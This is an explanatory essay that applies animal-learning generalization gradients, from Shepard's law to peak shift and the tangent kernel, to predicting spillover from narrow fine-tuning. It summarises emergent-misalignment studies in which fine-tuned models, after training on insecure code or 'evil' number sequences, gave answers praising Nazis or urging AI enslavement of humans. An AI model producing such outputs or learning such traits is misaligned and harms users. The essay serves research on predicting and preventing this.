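# Predicting how far fine-tuning updates spread, using generalization gradients from animal learning

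## What conditioned responses and narrow fine-tuning have in common

An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus tends to respond to similar ones too, which is called stimulus generalization. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed the evidence in *A century of generalization* and found much the same patterns in insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including humans. Language models seem to do something related. Developers often put a finished model through narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one limited kind, and the model's behaviour then also changes on prompts unlike those examples. We call this change spillover. Developers would like to know before training how far it will reach, and the animal results are an obvious place to look for a way to predict it.

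An experimenter lights a small disc with one colour and feeds a pigeon for pecking it, then lights it with other colours. According to Scientific American's *Experiments in Discrimination* (1958), the bird pecks at those too, at a rate that declines in proportion to the difference in wavelength.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code. Afterwards, its answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming sometimes included illegal advice, praise for Nazi ideology or claims that AIs should enslave humans.

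Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest that generalization looks similar across species either because of general properties of nervous mechanisms or because there are a limited number of good ways to cope with novelty. Either explanation could also apply to learners that are not animals, but neither guarantees that it applies to language models.

### The vocabulary of conditioning

In classical conditioning, an animal learns to react to a signal that comes before something it already reacts to. *SSCC TD*, a paper on a computer model of conditioning, describes an experiment in which Pavlov showed a dog two luminous shapes, a circle that was followed by food and a square that never was. The dog at first responded to both shapes, but after enough training it salivated only at the circle. In operant conditioning, the animal has to act, for example by pecking, to get food. The food is the reinforcement,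 the outcome that strengthens the response.

Psychologists call a stimulus an S+ if responses are reinforced while it is present, and an S− if they are not. Pavlov's circle was an S+ and the square an S−. Discrimination training mixes trials of both kinds, so that the learner must tell the stimuli apart. The pigeon above was trained with only an S+.

When the experimenter stops giving food after training, the animal gradually stops responding, which is called extinction. Generalization is usually tested during extinction. The experimenter shows the old stimulus and several new ones and counts responses to each, but rewards none of them, because rewarding responses to a new stimulus would train the animal on it. *Chapter 7* of a University of Louisiana textbook on learning points out that the animal may be learning during the test that the new stimuli bring no food, so the test itself includes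 a little discrimination training. One remedy is to test each group of animals on a single new stimulus and compare the groups. It also helps to train on a variable-interval schedule, where food becomes available only after unpredictable waits. Birds trained this way take a long time to stop responding, so the experimenter can collect a fair number of responses to many stimuli.

Unlike an animal, a language model does not learn from being tested, even on a thousand prompts, because its weights (the numbers that determine its output) stay fixed while it answers.

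### The vocabulary of fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Fine-tuning starts from a model that can already do this well and adjusts its weights on new examples, each made of a prompt *x* and a desired response *y*. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

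Here θ stands for all the weights and *y_t* for the *t*-th token of the desired response. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.5 adds about 0.7. A gradient step then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets the size of the update. Training repeats this step on batch after batch of examples.

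Researchers often use a variant called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which needs fewer computing resources. It freezes a weight matrix *W* and trains only a small addition to it, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is a tall thin matrix and *A* a short wide one. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, full training adjusts 25 million numbers, while LoRA at its smallest setting, rank 1, adjusts 10,000. Even with so few trained numbers, the addition acts on every prompt that passes through the layer.

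Spillover is possible because the loss covers only the prompts in the training set. If every example is a coding request, the effect on the model's advice about marriage depends entirely on how the two kinds of prompt share weights.

The word "gradient" has different meanings in psychology and machine learning. In psychology, a generalization gradient is a curve of response strength against a stimulus's distance from the trained one, which an experimenter draws from behaviour after training. In machine learning, the gradient is ∇L, a list of the loss's slopes with one entry per weight, which the training program recomputes at every step. A steep generalization gradient means that the learner responds much less to stimuli slightly different from the trained one, while a steep loss gradient means that a small change in the weights would change the loss a lot.

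The conditioning terms also apply only loosely to fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning has no reward. Instead, the model receives the full correct response, and the gradient step acts as reinforcement by making that response more probable. Prompts whose desired responses show the behaviour of interest, called the trait, correspond to S+, and similar examples without the trait, called contrast data, correspond to S−.

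### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues first reported their result in February 2025, and it has become the standard example of spillover. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks, where each response was only code with a security vulnerability, without any comment or warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of held-out coding tasks, as intended.

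The test for spillover used eight open questions, including one about what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second copy of GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and again for coherence. According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the researchers threw out answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. This broad harmfulness after training on one narrow kind of bad example is called emergent misalignment.

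The rate depended heavily on the model. With the same training data and questions, it rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, and was close to zero in the small GPT-4o-mini. An account based only on the distance between prompts will have trouble explaining this difference. At best, it can predict how the trait is distributed across prompts, but something else must determine the overall level.

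Three control groups helped narrow down the cause. One was trained on the same coding prompts with secure answers, and another was trained to comply with harmful requests. The third was trained on the same insecure code, but with prompts in which the user openly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. None showed comparable misalignment, and Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent a reader would infer behind the answers matters more than their content.

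In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the classroom control but added talk of preparing class materials to the test questions, so that they resembled the training prompts. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average, compared with almost never for the bare questions. GPT-4o's rate stayed at 0.3%. At least for GPT-4.1, the control had looked safer than it was partly because the bare questions were too unlike its training data.

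In the original experiments, too, misalignment was more common when test prompts resembled the training data. Asking the insecure-code models to answer in a Python template raised the rate of misaligned answers, even in models that had shown none on the plain questions. In a variant without code, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 14,927 number sequences, full of numbers like 666, written by a model instructed to be evil. Misalignment was strongest when the test question had the same format as the training data, with a series of numbers before it and a demand for a short list after it.

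Stopping training early enough to avoid misalignment would leave the task only partly learned. When an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, was tested every ten training steps, the versions learning secure and insecure code began to differ in their coding before step 40 and in their misalignment only after it. From there, the coding kept improving as the misalignment grew.

A pigeon trained to peck at one colour gives other colours the same peck, but a model fine-tuned on insecure code mostly does not reply with insecure code when asked about its plans as world ruler. It produces a kind of harm that was absent from its training examples. The two cases are parallel only if "harmful answer" counts as a single response, a decision the experimenter made through the grading prompt. A trait such as answering in German is closer to a peck, because the trained and tested responses are plainly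 the same. The training stimuli also differ. The pigeon was trained on one wavelength and the model on 6,000 different prompts, so for the model "distance from S+" has to mean distance from a set of points or from its centre.

### Five claims that can fail separately

"Do the animal results predict spillover?" is too coarse a question to test. It contains at least five claims.

1. Spillover falls with distance. The less a prompt resembles the training examples, the weaker the trait. The format effects above fit this, but they leave open which resemblance matters. Askin (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that misalignment carried over more strongly to prompts that shared the training data's task than to prompts that shared its domain.

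2. The curve has a predictable shape. In work on humans, *Is Generalization General?* distinguishes two main forms after simple discrimination training. A bell-shaped curve usually indicates that the learner goes by similarity, and a curve that keeps climbing past the trained stimulus, or levels off in an S, that the learner has picked up a rule.

3. Contrast data narrow the curve, as the square eventually did for Pavlov's dog. Dubiński and colleagues mixed recipes for poisonous fish dishes with a larger number of harmless recipes for other food. With one poisonous recipe in five, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, and never to one bored on a road trip.

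4. Contrast data move the curve's peak. After discrimination training, animals often respond most to a stimulus they never saw in training, one that lies beyond S+ on the side away from S−. This is peak shift. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to answer in German when a prompt's formality is 5 on a ten-point scale, and in English when it is 4. Peak shift would put the most reliable German at 6 or so.

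5. Cues compete for the trait. The insecure-code prompts have several things in common, among them the Python, the template to fill in and the request for help, and the trait could attach to any of them. In animals, cues presented together share a limited amount of learning. If that holds for models, adding one more reliable cue to every training example, such as a fixed phrase, should loosen the hold of the others.

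Peak shift would be much stronger evidence for the parallel than a decline with distance. Almost any smooth function adjusted at a few points will change most near those points, so a decline with distance would be unsurprising even without the findings from animal learning. Smoothness alone gives no reason to expect peak shift, in which the strongest response occurs at a point outside the training data.

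### Prediction or analogy

As far as Betley and colleagues know, nobody predicted emergent misalignment. It is easy to redescribe it afterwards in the language of conditioning. But unless the measure of distance is fixed before the results are in, any prompt that draws a misaligned answer can be called "near" the training data, and no result could count against the theory. Conditioning would then be an analogy, perhaps a helpful one for thinking up experiments, but it could not predict how far a fine-tuning update spreads.

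To make a forecast, a researcher has to fix the distance measure, the test prompts, the scoring of the trait and the expected curve before training starts. The forecast must then do better than simple alternatives. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) come closest to this so far in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured distances inside the model before fine-tuning it, and found an average rank correlation of −0.73 between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the later answers, compared with −0.07 for models without the fine-tuning. This is real evidence, but it is weaker than −0.73 suggests, because the correlation is between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides most of the scatter between single prompts. They also chose which layer of the network to report after seeing which gave the best correlation, although many other layers showed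 the same trend.

They also examined whether the open-endedness of the prompts could explain the trend. A request for a poem, for example, can go wrong in more ways than a request for a translation. In three of their four training sets, the more open-ended prompts were also closer to the training data, so open-endedness could explain part of the trend there, but it could not in the insecure-code set. Another possible explanation is how thoroughly the model has learned its task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment mostly rises as the training loss falls. But the loss is one number for a whole training run, so while it may help forecast how much misalignment there will be, it cannot identify which prompts will produce it.

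A good forecast also has to predict where an update won't spread. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that fine-tuning can generalize so narrowly that a model fails to apply new information where a person would expect it to. Updates can also spread further than expected. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training on number sequences written by a misaligned model could make a model misaligned, even after every number with a negative association was removed. The wording of those sequences has almost nothing in common with a question about marriage or money, so a distance measure based only on wording would fail to predict this spread. To predict it, a measure based on the model's internals would have to place the sequences and the question close together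 before any training on the numbers.

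## The generalization gradient and its shape

To forecast spillover, a researcher has to know how quickly the trait should fade with distance from the training data and whether any of it should remain far away. Both depend on the shape of the generalization gradient. Most of what psychologists know about that shape builds on an experiment Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish published in 1956 as *Discriminability and Stimulus Generalization*.

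### Guttman and Kalish's pigeons

Guttman and Kalish trained four groups of pigeons to peck at a lit disc. Each group saw a single colour, with a wavelength of 530, 550, 580 or 600 nanometres (green to orange, to a human eye). Pecking brought food on a variable-interval schedule with an average wait of one minute. During the test, pecking no longer brought food, and the disc showed eleven wavelengths for 30 seconds each. The birds saw the whole set twelve times in varying random orders, so that no colour appeared more than the others in the early minutes, when the birds still pecked fast. This gave a complete curve for each bird.

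All four groups pecked most at or very near the wavelength they had trained on, and the curves fell steeply on both sides. Birds trained at 580 nm still pecked a good deal at 570 and 590, but little at colours 40 nm away.

Guttman and Kalish expected the four curves to differ in steepness, because pigeons tell neighbouring hues apart more easily in some parts of the spectrum than in others. If an animal responds to a new colour because it has trouble distinguishing it from the old one, the curve should be steep where discrimination is easy and shallow where it is hard. Guttman and Kalish compared their slopes with the measurements of pigeon hue discrimination then available, from 1933, and did not find this relation.

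That result is weaker than it looks because it depends on the accuracy of the 1933 measurements. If they had the easy and hard regions in the wrong places, the comparison would have failed even if the expected relation was real. Honig and Urcuioli (1981) returned to the question after 25 years of further work in *The legacy of Guttman and Kalish (1956)*, and emphasized newer studies that had reassessed how well pigeons discriminate hues. By then, Wright had worked out scales on which each step is equally noticeable to a pigeon, in *Construction of equal-hue discriminability scales for the pigeon* (1978). On such a scale, 10 nm in one part of the spectrum can cover more of these steps than 10 nm in another, so a curve that looked steep in nanometres may have an ordinary slope.

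The slope also depends on how long the test lasts. As extinction goes on, animals stop responding to the unfamiliar stimuli sooner than to the trained one, so the curve gets steeper. *Steepened generalization gradients after massed extinction to the CS* reports that even extinction carried out before the test steepened the curve. Two laboratories could therefore train birds in the same way but measure different slopes because they used different amounts of extinction.

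### Shepard's derivation

In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (1987), Roger Shepard asked what generalization gradient a sensible learner should have. He imagined a bird that has eaten one worm, found it good, and now meets another that looks slightly different. Other worms of the first one's kind are presumably good too, but the bird does not know how much that kind varies. Shepard called the set of stimuli that share the outcome the consequential region. The gradient follows from the bird's uncertainty about how large this region is and where it lies.

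Suppose that the stimuli differ along one line, and that the region is a stretch of that line with length *s*. It contains the trained stimulus but could extend to either side. Of all the positions in which it covers the trained stimulus, a fraction (*s* − *d*)/*s* also cover a second stimulus at distance *d*. The probability that the second stimulus shares the consequence is therefore

$$P(d \mid s) = 1 - \frac{d}{s} \quad \text{if } s > d, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

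A learner who knew *s* would have a gradient that ran straight down and hit zero at *d* = *s*.

The bird does not know *s*, so it has to average over the possible sizes. Suppose it knows only that regions have an average size μ. The distribution that adds the least further information, which statisticians call the maximum-entropy distribution, is then (1/μ)exp(−*s*/μ). But a large region is more likely to include any given worm than a small one, in proportion to its size. Among regions that do include the worm, the sizes therefore follow

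$$p(s) = \frac{s}{\mu^2}\, e^{-s/\mu}.$$

Averaging the straight lines over these sizes gives

$$P(d) = \int_d^\infty \left(1 - \frac{d}{s}\right)\frac{s}{\mu^2}\,e^{-s/\mu}\,ds = \frac{1}{\mu^2}\int_d^\infty (s-d)\,e^{-s/\mu}\,ds.$$

Substituting *u* = *s* − *d* moves a factor of exp(−*d*/μ) outside the integral. What remains inside is *u* exp(−*u*/μ), which integrates to μ² and cancels the fraction in front:

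$$P(d) = e^{-d/\mu}.$$

With μ = 10, the pieces work out as follows.

| Distance *d* | Share of regions longer than *d* | Average chance that one of these also covers the new stimulus | *P*(*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.736 | 1/2 | 0.368 |
| 20 | 0.406 | 1/3 | 0.135 |

Every further 10 units multiply the probability by the same 0.368.

The result depends on several assumptions. The region has no gaps, and the trained stimulus is no more likely to be in its middle than near its edge. The learner has one positive example and no negative ones; more examples change the calculation, as Bayesian accounts of learning show. The learner also responds in proportion to the probability and can tell the stimuli apart, since the theory is about what a learner infers from a difference it has noticed.

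The least obvious assumption is that consequential regions are about as large in one part of the line as in another, which will not be true of every physical scale. Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, argue that natural selection would favour a mental space with this property. Language models did not evolve by natural selection, but their pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) might have had a similar effect.

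The distribution of sizes matters much less. For any *p*(*s*), differentiating the average twice gives

$$P''(d) = \frac{p(d)}{d} \ge 0,$$

so the curve always falls fastest at the start and then levels off. A different guess about sizes changes how exactly exponential it is, but cannot give it a rounded top.

Shepard and Kannappan also built the theory into a small neural network. Its 20 inputs represented a series of stimuli, such as tones of rising pitch. Each hidden unit responded to a range of neighbouring inputs, and units with wider ranges responded more weakly. Rewarding a response strengthened its link to every active hidden unit, so another tone produced the response to the extent that it activated the same units. After the network was trained on the tenth tone, the response weakened exponentially with distance from that tone in both directions.

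But Shepard and Kannappan had built the exponential into the connections between inputs and hidden units, which they held fixed in this simulation, and training only made it visible in behaviour. More training multiplied the whole curve by a constant without changing its shape. If fine-tuning worked this way, a longer run would strengthen the trait by the same factor on near and distant prompts, until it reached its maximum on the near ones.

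The built-in weights can be simpler than that. The network in *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* produces a near-exponential curve by representing stimuli as single features and pairs of features. Suppose two stimuli have four features each. If all four match, the stimuli share ten elements, made up of four features and six pairs. They share six elements if three features match, three if two match, and one if only one matches. The overlap drops quickly at first and then more slowly, because each mismatch also removes the shared pairs that included that feature, and there are fewer of those pairs each time.

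### Exponential or Gaussian

Shepard had a good deal of supporting data. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* (Chater and Vitányi, 2003) lists confusions between speech sounds, circles of different sizes, and hues, for pigeons as well as people. To find the distances, Shepard used a statistical method that takes only the rank order of the confusions and searches for an arrangement of points that fits it. The method does not assume an exponential, but it fits the distance axis to the data, and stretching that axis can turn one declining curve into another.

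In their review of animal experiments, Ghirlanda and Enquist instead found that a Gaussian, a bell curve of the form exp(−*d*²), described gradients on rearrangement dimensions better than an exponential. On these dimensions, one of two kinds they distinguish, the total stimulation stays the same and only its distribution over the sense organs changes, as when a light changes wavelength. The gradient peaks close to the familiar stimulus.

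On an intensity dimension such as loudness, responding often keeps rising beyond the trained stimulus as intensity increases, so some new stimuli draw considerably more responding than the trained one. Size can work the same way. In *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, rats that had learned to approach a panel of a certain length responded more strongly to longer panels than to shorter ones, and preferred a panel twice as long to the one they had trained with. An exponential or Gaussian centred on S+ can't describe this pattern, because both peak at the trained stimulus. Prompts have dimensions that resemble intensity, such as how urgent a request is or how much harm it invites. On these dimensions, a forecast based on distance alone could predict that an update's effect weakens when it actually strengthens.

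For rearrangement dimensions, the argument is about the gradient's peak. A Gaussian has a rounded peak, so a small change in the stimulus barely reduces responding, whereas Shepard's averaging always produces a sharp peak. Adjusting the sizes of the regions therefore cannot explain a truly Gaussian gradient. To explain one, the theory needs an added assumption, usually that perception is noisy. If an animal sometimes perceives 550 nm as 555 and sometimes as 545, the sharp peak of an exponential becomes rounded. *Is Generalization General?* credits Shepard himself with this observation, and adds that we would also expect a Gaussian if animals generalize by the overlap between the stimuli's features.

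Chater and Vitányi think that noise could reconcile the two camps, with Gaussian curves coming from experiments where the stimuli are hard to tell apart and exponential curves from those where they are easy to tell apart. This is plausible, but it makes the exponential harder to refute. Unless someone has separately measured how well the animals discriminate, a defender can blame any rounded curve on perception. Chater and Vitányi also point out that curve fitting is often inconclusive, even with very large data sets.

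Unlike animals, language models have no perceptual noise. Two prompts that differ by one character always reach the model as different inputs, which removes one reason to expect a gradient with a rounded top. The other reason remains, because a model could still generalize through overlap between internal features that respond in a graded way.

For spillover, the far end of the curve matters more than the peak. Suppose a trait is 37% as strong at distance 10 as at the training data, which fits both an exponential and a Gaussian curve. At distance 20, the exponential predicts 14% and the Gaussian 2%. At distance 30, they predict 5% and about 0.01%. A few hundred sampled answers at distance 30 would be enough to tell the two curves apart, provided the distance scale was fixed beforehand. A developer who assumed a Gaussian would regard prompts at that distance as safe. If the curve were exponential,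 one answer in twenty would still show the trait, assuming the model always showed it on the training prompts.

Averaging can also produce a smooth curve that no individual shows. If each bird in a flock pecks at full rate up to its own cut-off distance and never beyond it, the group average at distance *d* is the share of birds whose cut-off is farther away than *d*. If the cut-offs are exponentially distributed, that average is exactly Shepard's curve. *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour* notes that gradients take diverse shapes both between people and within the same person. With a language model, the corresponding mistake would be to average over many prompts at the same distance. A rate of 30% could mean that every prompt produces the trait in 30% of samples, or that 30% of the prompts always produce it. Sampling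 each prompt repeatedly would distinguish these cases.

### Other routes to the same curve

Shepard's argument treats items as points in a space, but it is hard to see how the plot of *Hamlet* could be represented that way. Chater and Vitányi replace spatial distance with the length of the shortest computer program that turns one item into the other. A photograph and its negative are far apart pixel by pixel but very close by this measure, because "swap black and white" is a short program. Chater and Vitányi prove that, if the confusion probabilities are computable, confusions between randomly chosen items follow the exponential law with a probability that approaches one.

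The reason comes from information theory. An efficient code uses about log₂(1/*p*) bits for an outcome with probability *p*, so an outcome that takes *k* bits to specify has a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ. Measuring distance in bits therefore makes an exponential gradient hard to avoid. However, no algorithm can compute the shortest program in general, so we cannot use the result to calculate how far apart two particular prompts are.

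Chris Sims took a route through efficient coding in *Efficient Coding Explains the Universal Law of Generalization in Human Perception* (2018). Sims treats perception as a channel that can carry only so much information, so some errors are inevitable, and asks which errors a well-designed channel would make. If mistaking *x* for *y* has a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), the best channel makes that mistake with probability

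$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(y)\, e^{-\lambda c(x,y)}.$$

Mistakes become exponentially rarer as their cost rises. The rate of this decline, λ, grows with the channel's capacity, so a learner with more capacity has a steeper gradient. Sims supported the account with data from experiments in which people identified stimuli. However, the formula is exponential in cost, which need not be the same as distance. If the cost grows with the square of the distance, the gradient is Gaussian.

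Frank (2018), in *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception*, argues that most of this machinery is unnecessary. Frank's premise is that adding a constant to every value on a perceptual scale should change nothing of substance, so shifting the scale by α may multiply the response curve *f* by a constant but must not change its form.

$$f(x + \alpha) = \kappa_\alpha f(x)$$

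For very small shifts this becomes *f*′(*x*) = −λ*f*(*x*), whose solution is an exponential. If the scale is a sum of squared differences along several equally weighted dimensions, the exponential becomes a Gaussian in Euclidean distance.

The unification is neat, but it mostly moves the difficulty to showing that a scale is shift-invariant in this sense. Frank also proves the converse, that an exponential curve implies such a scale, so a scale is shift-invariant exactly when responding declines exponentially along it. Only an experiment can establish whether the cosine distance between two prompts inside a model is such a scale.

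None of these arguments determines the width of the gradient either. Shepard's μ and the λ of Sims and Frank are free parameters that a researcher would have to measure for each model and perhaps for each trait. Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) show in *Bound by semanticity* that width involves a trade-off. In their simplest model, two items count as similar if they lie within a certain reach of each other. The model is best at judging which of two items is closer to a third when that reach covers half the space, and it is then right 75% of the time. At that reach, however, it recognizes an item it has just been shown only 75% of the time, because it can't tell the item from its neighbours. A shorter reach improves recognition but makes the similarity judgments worse.

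They also trained a small neural network, which developed its own limited range of generalization. Its performance closely followed the theoretical curves for similarity that falls linearly with distance, as it does for Shepard's learner who already knows the size of the region. This result comes from one small network on a simple task, but it is a reason not to assume that a network's gradient must have an exponential tail.

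Most tests of the law have supported it. In *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* (2000), Ken Cheng trained honeybees to find food near a landmark and then moved the food container. The bees' searching declined exponentially with changes in both distance and direction from the landmark. Cheng took the distance scales from theory, which answers the complaint that Shepard fitted his to the data. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2024), by Raja Marjieh and colleagues, tested photographs instead of tones and coloured patches, using 390,819 generalization judgments from 2,406 people. Generalization again fell quickly at first and then levelled off. This supports the law in its broad form for stimuli nearly as complicated as prompts, but many curves besides the exponential have that shape.

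### Lashley and Wade's objection

Pavlov explained generalization as excitation spreading through the brain from the point that the trained stimulus activates to neighbouring points. Karl Lashley and Marjorie Wade rejected this in *The Pavlovian Theory of Generalization* (1946), arguing that conditioning does not spread at all. In their view, an animal trained on a single red light has learned to respond to a light, but may not have registered that its colour matters. Colour becomes a dimension for the animal only after it has compared colours and found that they have different consequences. Until then, it should respond to all colours alike.

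Guttman and Kalish's birds produced steep curves after training on one colour, but they are not a clear counterexample because they had other opportunities to compare colours. They had spent their lives telling grain from gravel, and during the test they saw eleven colours in quick succession. Testing each group on a single new colour prevents comparisons during the test. Ruling out the effect of earlier experience requires animals that have never seen a second colour.

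Neil Peterson raised ducklings under sodium lamps, which give off light of almost a single wavelength, and reported in 1962 that they later pecked about equally at every colour, as Lashley and Wade would have predicted. However, later experiments with birds raised in similar light mostly found ordinary peaked gradients, and Honig and Urcuioli describe the literature on early rearing as limited. The strong form of the objection is therefore probably wrong for colour. Pigeons' eyes and brains seem to arrange hues in order without the birds having to learn the order.

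A weaker form has held up better, namely that the dimension the experimenter varies may not be the one the animal perceives. *The probabilistic and dynamic nature of perception in human generalization behavior* argues that generalization research still tends to equate physical and perceived differences, and that it overlooks how learning can change perception. A flat gradient may mean that the animal generalizes widely, or that it didn't notice the difference between the stimuli. Peck counts alone can't distinguish these explanations, so a separate test of discrimination is needed.

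Any generalization gradient in a language model must come from training, since the model has no evolved eyes and usually answers each test prompt in a fresh conversation, where it can't compare the prompts. Pretraining gives it an enormous number of comparisons to learn from, and to predict the next word well, it has to tell German from English and a recipe from a contract. It therefore starts fine-tuning more like an ordinary pigeon than like a duckling raised under a sodium lamp, and it could show a peaked gradient even if every fine-tuning example has the trait.

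Lashley and Wade's argument should apply best to differences that hardly ever mattered in pretraining. Suppose every fine-tuning prompt carries the support-ticket number 48213. A ticket number's closeness to 48213 doesn't help predict the text that follows, so pretraining did little to make the model represent ticket numbers in order. If Lashley and Wade are right, the trait should be as strong with ticket 91750 as with ticket 48214.

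## What counts as near: similarity for an animal and for a network

If a model has never learned the order of ticket numbers, their distance on the number line may not predict spillover. A forecast therefore has to specify how to measure distance as well as the curve describing how spillover changes with it.

### Physical and psychological distance

The physical distance between two stimuli is a difference that an instrument can measure, such as 10 nanometres of wavelength. Psychological distance is how different the stimuli are to the animal, which researchers have to infer from its behaviour.

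Shepard inferred it from confusions. Suppose people have learned a different response to each of several colours, and let *p_ij* be the probability that they give colour *i*'s response when they see colour *j*. Rustom, Öğmen and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization*, restate Shepard's measure of generalization between two colours as

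$$g_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{p_{ij}\,p_{ji}}{p_{ii}\,p_{jj}}}.$$

Mistakes go in the numerator and correct responses in the denominator. If people get each of two colours right 80% of the time and mistake it for the other 20% of the time, *g* is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

Shepard's statistical method, multidimensional scaling, then turns these numbers into a map. The map depends on how differences combine across dimensions. If two shapes differ by 3 in width and 4 in height, they are 5 apart in a straight line (Euclidean distance) but 7 apart if the differences are added (Manhattan distance). Shepard suggested Euclidean distance for simple stimuli such as colours and Manhattan distance for more complex ones such as shapes.

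This method risks being circular, because the distances come from the generalization they are meant to explain. Scaling can still fail, though, because ten colours on a line have 45 pairs but only ten positions, so most sets of confusions would not fit any arrangement. It is safer to get the distances from one experiment, such as a test of how well pigeons tell hues apart, and use them to predict the results of another.

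The same danger exists with networks, even though we can inspect their internals. Rustom and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on 3,019 photographs of clearly visible and camouflaged animals in 15 classes. They tested whether the network's activation for, say, "frog" declined with a picture's distance from the centre of the cluster of frog pictures. When they used the cluster's average as its centre, activation fell with distance for some pictures and rose for others. They then searched a grid of alternative centres for one from which activation fell steadily, and called that the "true center".

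A declining curve found in this way is weak evidence for Shepard's law, because the search would have rejected any centre that gave a different curve. The activations and the distances also came from the same 15 output numbers, so they were likely to be related anyway.

### Four distances between prompts

The simplest measure of distance between two prompts is how much their wording differs. Anyone can compute it before training, but it places "How do I kill a Python process?" near "How do I kill a python?", even though the first is about software and the second is about a snake.

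Embedding distance captures similarity of meaning better. A separate model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The embeddings are computed without the model that will be fine-tuned, so the distances are the same whichever model that is.

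Representation distance applies the same formula to activations inside the model. Li and colleagues used it for the correlations with harmful answers mentioned earlier. Researchers have to make choices such as which layer to read and whether to average over the prompt's tokens. A deeper limitation is that activations describe how the model processes a prompt now, whereas spillover depends on how a change in the weights will alter that processing.

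The tangent kernel compares two prompts by their parameter gradients. A prompt's parameter gradient lists, for each weight, how much the output for that prompt would change if the weight changed slightly. Two prompts are close if their outputs depend on the same weights in the same way.

### The one-step rule

To see why this is the right comparison for a small training step, take a model with a single output number *f*(*x*), such as a score for how German its answer is. We train it on one prompt *x* with the target *y*, using the squared loss ½(*f*(*x*) − *y*)². The loss gradient is the error times the parameter gradient, so one step changes the weights by

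$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,(f(x) - y)\,\nabla_\theta f(x).$$

For any other prompt *x*′, a small change in the weights changes the output by approximately the parameter gradient at *x*′ times that change:

$$\Delta f(x') \approx \nabla_\theta f(x') \cdot \Delta\theta.$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the one-step rule:

$$\Delta f(x') = -\eta\,K(x',x)\,(f(x)-y), \qquad K(x',x) = \nabla_\theta f(x')\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x).$$

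Suppose the model has two weights, and prompts *a*, *b* and *c* have parameter gradients (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). We train on *a*, whose output is 0 and should be 1, with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Prompt | Parameter gradient | *K* with *a* | Change in output | Share of *a*'s own change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| *b* | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| *c* | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

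The output for *c* depends only on the second weight, and the step changed only the first, so the output stays the same no matter how similar the wording of *c* is to that of *a*.

All three gradients have length 1. If we double *b*'s gradient to (1.6, 1.2), the gradient's direction stays the same, but *b*'s output changes by 0.16, more than the output of the prompt we trained on. In general, the share is the cosine between the two gradients multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. The kernel is therefore not an ordinary distance, which would make every prompt closest to itself. It can also be negative, and then training on one prompt moves the other's output in the opposite direction.

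Representation distance captures part of the kernel. Consider a layer that multiplies incoming activations *h* by a weight matrix, and let δ list how strongly the final output depends on each number that leaves the layer. For a single token position, this layer contributes

$$K_{\text{layer}}(x',x) = (h'\cdot h)\,(\delta'\cdot\delta).$$

The first factor is similarity of representations. The second is similarity in how the rest of the network uses them, which representation distance does not measure. If training adjusts only the final layer of a model with one output, the second factor is constant and the kernel is just the overlap of the activations, as in Shepard and Kannappan's network.

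Fine-tuning uses many examples rather than one, and to first order their effects add:

$$\Delta f(x') = -\eta\sum_i K(x',x_i)\,(f(x_i)-y_i).$$

At least for small steps, the distance from a prompt to a set of 6,000 coding tasks therefore depends on every example in the set, not just the nearest one or the set's centre. Each example's influence is weighted by how wrong the model still is on it, and these influences add up, so a thousand weak ones in the same direction can outweigh one strong one. Contrast data enter the same sum but weaken the trait.

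*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared loss gradients for the insecure-code data and the classroom control, which pairs the same answers with a legitimate request. The prompts were similar in length and format. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, gradients were often similar within a dataset but often at right angles or opposed between datasets. Giordani concluded that the two framings pull the model in different and perhaps opposite directions.

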